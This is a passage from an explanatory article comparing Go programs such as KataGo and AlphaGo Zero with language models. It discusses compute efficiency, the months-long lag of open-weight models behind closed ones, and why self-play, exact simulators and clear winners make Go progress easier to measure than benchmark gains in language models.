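| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Open | 148.2 | 5,800 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Open | 151.6 | No estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Closed | 158.2 | No estimate |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the training compute. Its successor passed GPT-5's score in April 2026. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which was nearly seven points ahead. The elevenfold difference in compute is rough, because Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative and the margins of error on the scores overlap.

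In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, compared with its earlier estimate of three months. The true lag may be longer, since *How far behind are open models* concludes that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. In Go, Facebook's prototype could beat top professionals six months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, but by then DeepMind was no longer trying to stay ahead.

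A four-month lag also doesn't mean that small groups can train such models. Training Kimi K2.5 took more than 3,000 times as much compute as KataGo's 2019 run. Most people get access to these models because a well-funded company gives away the trained network.

### What Go has that most tasks lack

The rules of Go are exact, so a program can simulate any number of games without reaching an illegal position. Sokota and colleagues explicitly recommend their method for problems where developers can build fast, accurate simulators. Most work outside games has no such simulator, so a program can't find out how a business decision or a medical treatment would turn out by running a million exact simulations.

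Self-play also gives a Go program training data without any human work. Language models started from human-written text, and according to the Epoch AI essay, OpenAI and Anthropic each still spend billions of dollars on data. KataGo's saving came largely from producing and using games more efficiently. A similar saving for language models would reduce only part of that spending. It could apply more directly to programming and mathematics, where a computer can check many answers.

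Every finished game of Go has a winner, which gives the program a reliable training signal and lets researchers compare two programs by having them play. Language models have many abilities that don't improve together. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than expected from their overall ratings. A developer can also train a model to do well on popular benchmarks without making it equally good at real work. So a measured saving in compute may partly reflect better preparation for the test. That is much harder to rule out for language models than for a 400-game match between KataGo and ELF.
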